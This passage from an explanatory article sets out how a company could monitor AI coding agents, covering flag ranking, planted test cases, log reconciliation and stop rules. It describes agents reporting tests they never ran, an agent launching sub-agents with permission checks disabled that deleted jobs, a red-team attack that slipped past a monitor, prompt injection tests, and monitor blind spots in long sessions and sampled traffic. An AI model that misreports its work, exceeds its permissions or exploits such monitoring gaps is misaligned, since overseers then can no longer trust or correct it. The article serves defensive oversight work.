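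They need a second model to rank the flags. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its Mythos Preview model describes such a stage, which discards 95% of the first monitor's flags. Anthropic tested it by inserting five transcripts of planned misbehaviour into a day's traffic, and the second stage kept four. If the invented company's second stage did equally well, it would keep about 500 flags, 61 of them correct. Staff who reviewed 231 of these would find about 28 harmful actions a day, even if the second model ranked the 500 no better than chance.

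That leaves 100 reviews. Staff could use 50 of them to check flags that the second stage discarded. About 15 of the 9,500 flags discarded each day should be harmful actions, so staff would find two or three a month. If they start finding seven or eight, the ranking has got much worse. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where the first monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview had mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for other dangers.

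The last 50 reviews go to actions chosen at random from the whole day's work. Random checks are poor at finding rare harm. Even if staff used all 400 daily reviews this way, they would expect to find only one harmful action every 25 days. If they check 50 a day and find no harm in a month, they can conclude only that there are probably fewer than 2,000 harmful actions a day, which is 20 times the assumed number.

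Random checks are still useful because they don't depend on the monitor. They can reveal a common problem that the monitor's designers never thought of, such as agents reporting tests they haven't run. If 1% of actions had that fault, 50 random checks a day would find one every other day on average. They also give staff a sample of ordinary work to compare with the flagged actions.

Staff have to find harm while it can still be undone. If the company deletes its backups after 30 days, a wrong deletion that nobody reviews for 31 days can't be reversed. The age of the oldest unread flag in the top 500 is therefore worth watching. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and still didn't find an incident from January until August.

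The company could also have the monitor automatically refuse every flagged action. It would block about 95 of the 100 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. In Claude Code, the agent usually has to retry only once after a wrong refusal, so this may be worthwhile. Staff would still have to review refusals, because an agent may find another way to do the same damage, and nobody would otherwise learn why it tried.

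### Step 4: plant known cases every month

The company has assumed that its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions, and it can test this by planting actions it knows are harmful. Suppose it plants 100 a month and the monitor catches 95. The true rate is then probably between 89% and 98%. At 20 harmful irreversible actions a day, the monitor would miss between 12 and 66 a month.

If the monitor catches 90 the next month, the drop could easily be luck. A fall to 85 would be hard to explain by luck alone. Combining three months of tests would give a narrower range, but the company would take longer to notice a sudden failure.

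The planted cases should go through every stage, including human review. The company's monitor catches 95% of the harmful reversible actions, the second stage keeps 80% of those, and staff have time to review 46% of what remains. The whole process therefore finds about 35% of the harmful actions, and fewer if reviewers approve some by mistake. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag test cases but not how often those cases reach a person. It recommends that companies publish that share, the share of those cases that reviewers then escalate, and how long detection takes. Anthropic's test with five transcripts covers part of this, but its result of four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%.

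Staff shouldn't know which cases are planted, and the planted actions must not run. Anthropic met both conditions in its study of testers by changing only the text on the screen. If staff catch every planted case for several months, it may only be because the people who write the cases have run out of new ideas.

### What published tests have found

Developers and outside testers have published error rates for several monitors. The results depend greatly on the test cases:

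| Monitor | Test cases | Share caught | Ordinary work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's check | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 83% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's check | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 94.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's check, August 2026 | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 89% | Not published |
| Claude Code's check | Deliberately borderline requests | 19% | 19.8% |
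| Anthropic's internal monitor | Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% | 1% |
| Anthropic's internal monitor | The best attack an outside tester devised | About 0% | 1% |

The 83% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes because the agents really tried to take those actions. But it comes from only 52 cases, so the true share could be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. The sample also leaves out harmful actions that no employee or later check noticed, which are probably harder to catch.

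The 19% comes from a stress test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The testers wrote 128 requests for jobs such as cleaning up old files and restarting services, varying how specific each request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Code took 253 actions. An AI judge, with some human checking, decided that 142 of them went too far, and Claude Code's safeguards had stopped only 27 of those. Some of the rest never reached the automated check because Claude Code allows actions of that kind without one. Of the actions judged to go too far that did reach the check, it missed 70%. People could reasonably disagree about many borderline cases, so this figure partly measures how strict the judge was.

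The 0% comes from a three-week test in which a member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitor did well against most of the tester's medium-effort strategies, but the best one almost always got past it. An average over many kinds of attack can hide such a weakness, so the company should report results on its planted cases by type.

Long sessions also make harm harder to find. On one set of difficult cases, Anthropic's monitor caught 87%, but only 32% when testers put 200,000 tokens of harmless work both before and after the misbehaviour. Anthropic's real monitor should do better because it reads each session many times as it grows. The invented company should still plant some of its cases in the middle of long sessions.

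Repeating the same test scenarios can make a result look more certain than it is. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the automated check on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's Codex with its own automated reviewer. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate against Anthropic's models would probably be below 0.4%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and counting only the scenarios as independent raises that limit to about 4%. OpenAI has released a new version of its reviewer since the test.

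### Step 5: compare the logs with records the agents don't write

The monitor can only check actions that agents report to it. The company's database, mail server and cloud provider keep their own records of deletions and messages, so a program can compare those records with the agents' logs every night. The program should take each action in the outside records and look for it in the logs. Working from the logs instead would reveal actions that agents reported but never took, but it would miss any they didn't report.

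Suppose the outside records contain 5,030 irreversible actions in a day and the agents' logs contain 5,000. Employees may have taken some of the other 30, and the company can ask them. The rest came from agents that nobody was monitoring. A few unexplained actions every day would be worse than a month in which the monitor missed many planted cases, because the monitor's catch rate wouldn't apply to part of the work.

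A case like this happened at Anthropic, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own, but has no record that could confirm this.

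A lack of flags can also be a warning. The same commentary reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic switched off filters for dangerous biology questions in about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors. The setting also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught, so nothing looked unusual. In the invented company, a group of agents taking 10,000 actions a day should produce about 100 flags, and a day with none would almost certainly mean that the monitor wasn't working.

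Some developers have the monitor read only a sample of the work. Anthropic's monitor read both the prompt and the answer for 25% of the most important coding actions, but for only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which agents used tools. At 0.2%, a monitor has about a 10% chance of reading at least one of 50 harmful actions. The commentary notes that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since expanded its monitoring to cover most other internal use of its most capable agents.

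An agent's explanations can also mislead a monitor that reads them. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a summary by the technology company noze, reports that one monitor flagged 1% of the actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. Claude Code's check receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, and Anthropic found that adding the agent's own words made the check worse. But reasoning sometimes reveals a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action, so the company could use two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, and look closely at cases where they disagree.

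### Step 6: decide who acts, who pays and what stops the agents

Each flagged action on hold should have one named employee who must approve or refuse it, and each confirmed harm should have one named manager who must get it reversed and find the cause. Otherwise staff could do what the ad companies did and pass on a correct warning that nobody acts on.

The people who check the agents shouldn't depend on the managers who benefit from the agents' output. The invented company could pay the checkers from its security budget and hire an outside tester each year for a fixed fee, under a contract that those managers can't cancel.

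The company should write its rules for stopping before it needs them, because stopping will always look expensive on the day. Claude Code returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The invented company could add three rules for larger groups of agents:

- Stop the agents involved if staff confirm 35 or more harmful actions on hold in one day. With an average of 19, that would happen by chance about once in four years if the actions were unrelated, and more often if one faulty agent can cause many of them.
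- Stop irreversible actions if the monitor catches 85 or fewer of the month's 100 planted cases. A monitor that still caught 95% would almost never do so badly, while one that had slipped to 80% would fail in about nine months out of ten.
- Stop any kind of agent that turns out to have taken irreversible actions missing from its logs.

Each rule also needs a condition for restarting the agents and somebody with the authority to do it. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and kept some paused until staff could review them by hand. If managers at the invented company keep granting exceptions, or nobody has practised stopping the agents in months, the rules probably won't work in an emergency.

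### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes the monitor's two error rates and keeps the rest of the plan the same. The last row also assumes that reviewers approve half of the harmful actions they examine, because they fail to recognise them:

| Assumption | Irreversible harm stopped, out of 20 | Reversible harm found, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 19 | 28 |
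| Catches 83%, wrongly flags 1% | 17 | 25 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 19 | 61 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 19 | 11 |
| Catches 83%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 17 | 53 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%, and reviewers recognise half | 10 | 14 |

For reversible actions, false alarms matter far more than missed harm because they use up the staff's time. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.4% more than doubles the number of harmful actions found. Anthropic published the 83% and 0.4% rates for Claude Code's check on real actions. At those rates, staff would deal with 70 harmful actions a day instead of 47.

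For irreversible actions, the catch rate matters more, because staff can already review every flag. At an 83% catch rate, three or four harmful actions a day get past the monitor instead of one. The company might therefore set its monitor to flag irreversible actions more readily and other actions less readily. But if the monitor flagged as readily as the fast first stage of Claude Code's check, which wrongly flags 8.5% of actions by itself, the 5,000 irreversible actions would produce about 440 flags a day, more than the staff could review.

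Reviewers who recognise only half of the harm do more damage than a monitor that misses 17%, because their mistakes affect both columns. Anthropic's testers recognised far less than half. The company should therefore test how often its own reviewers recognise planted cases before it pays for a better monitor.
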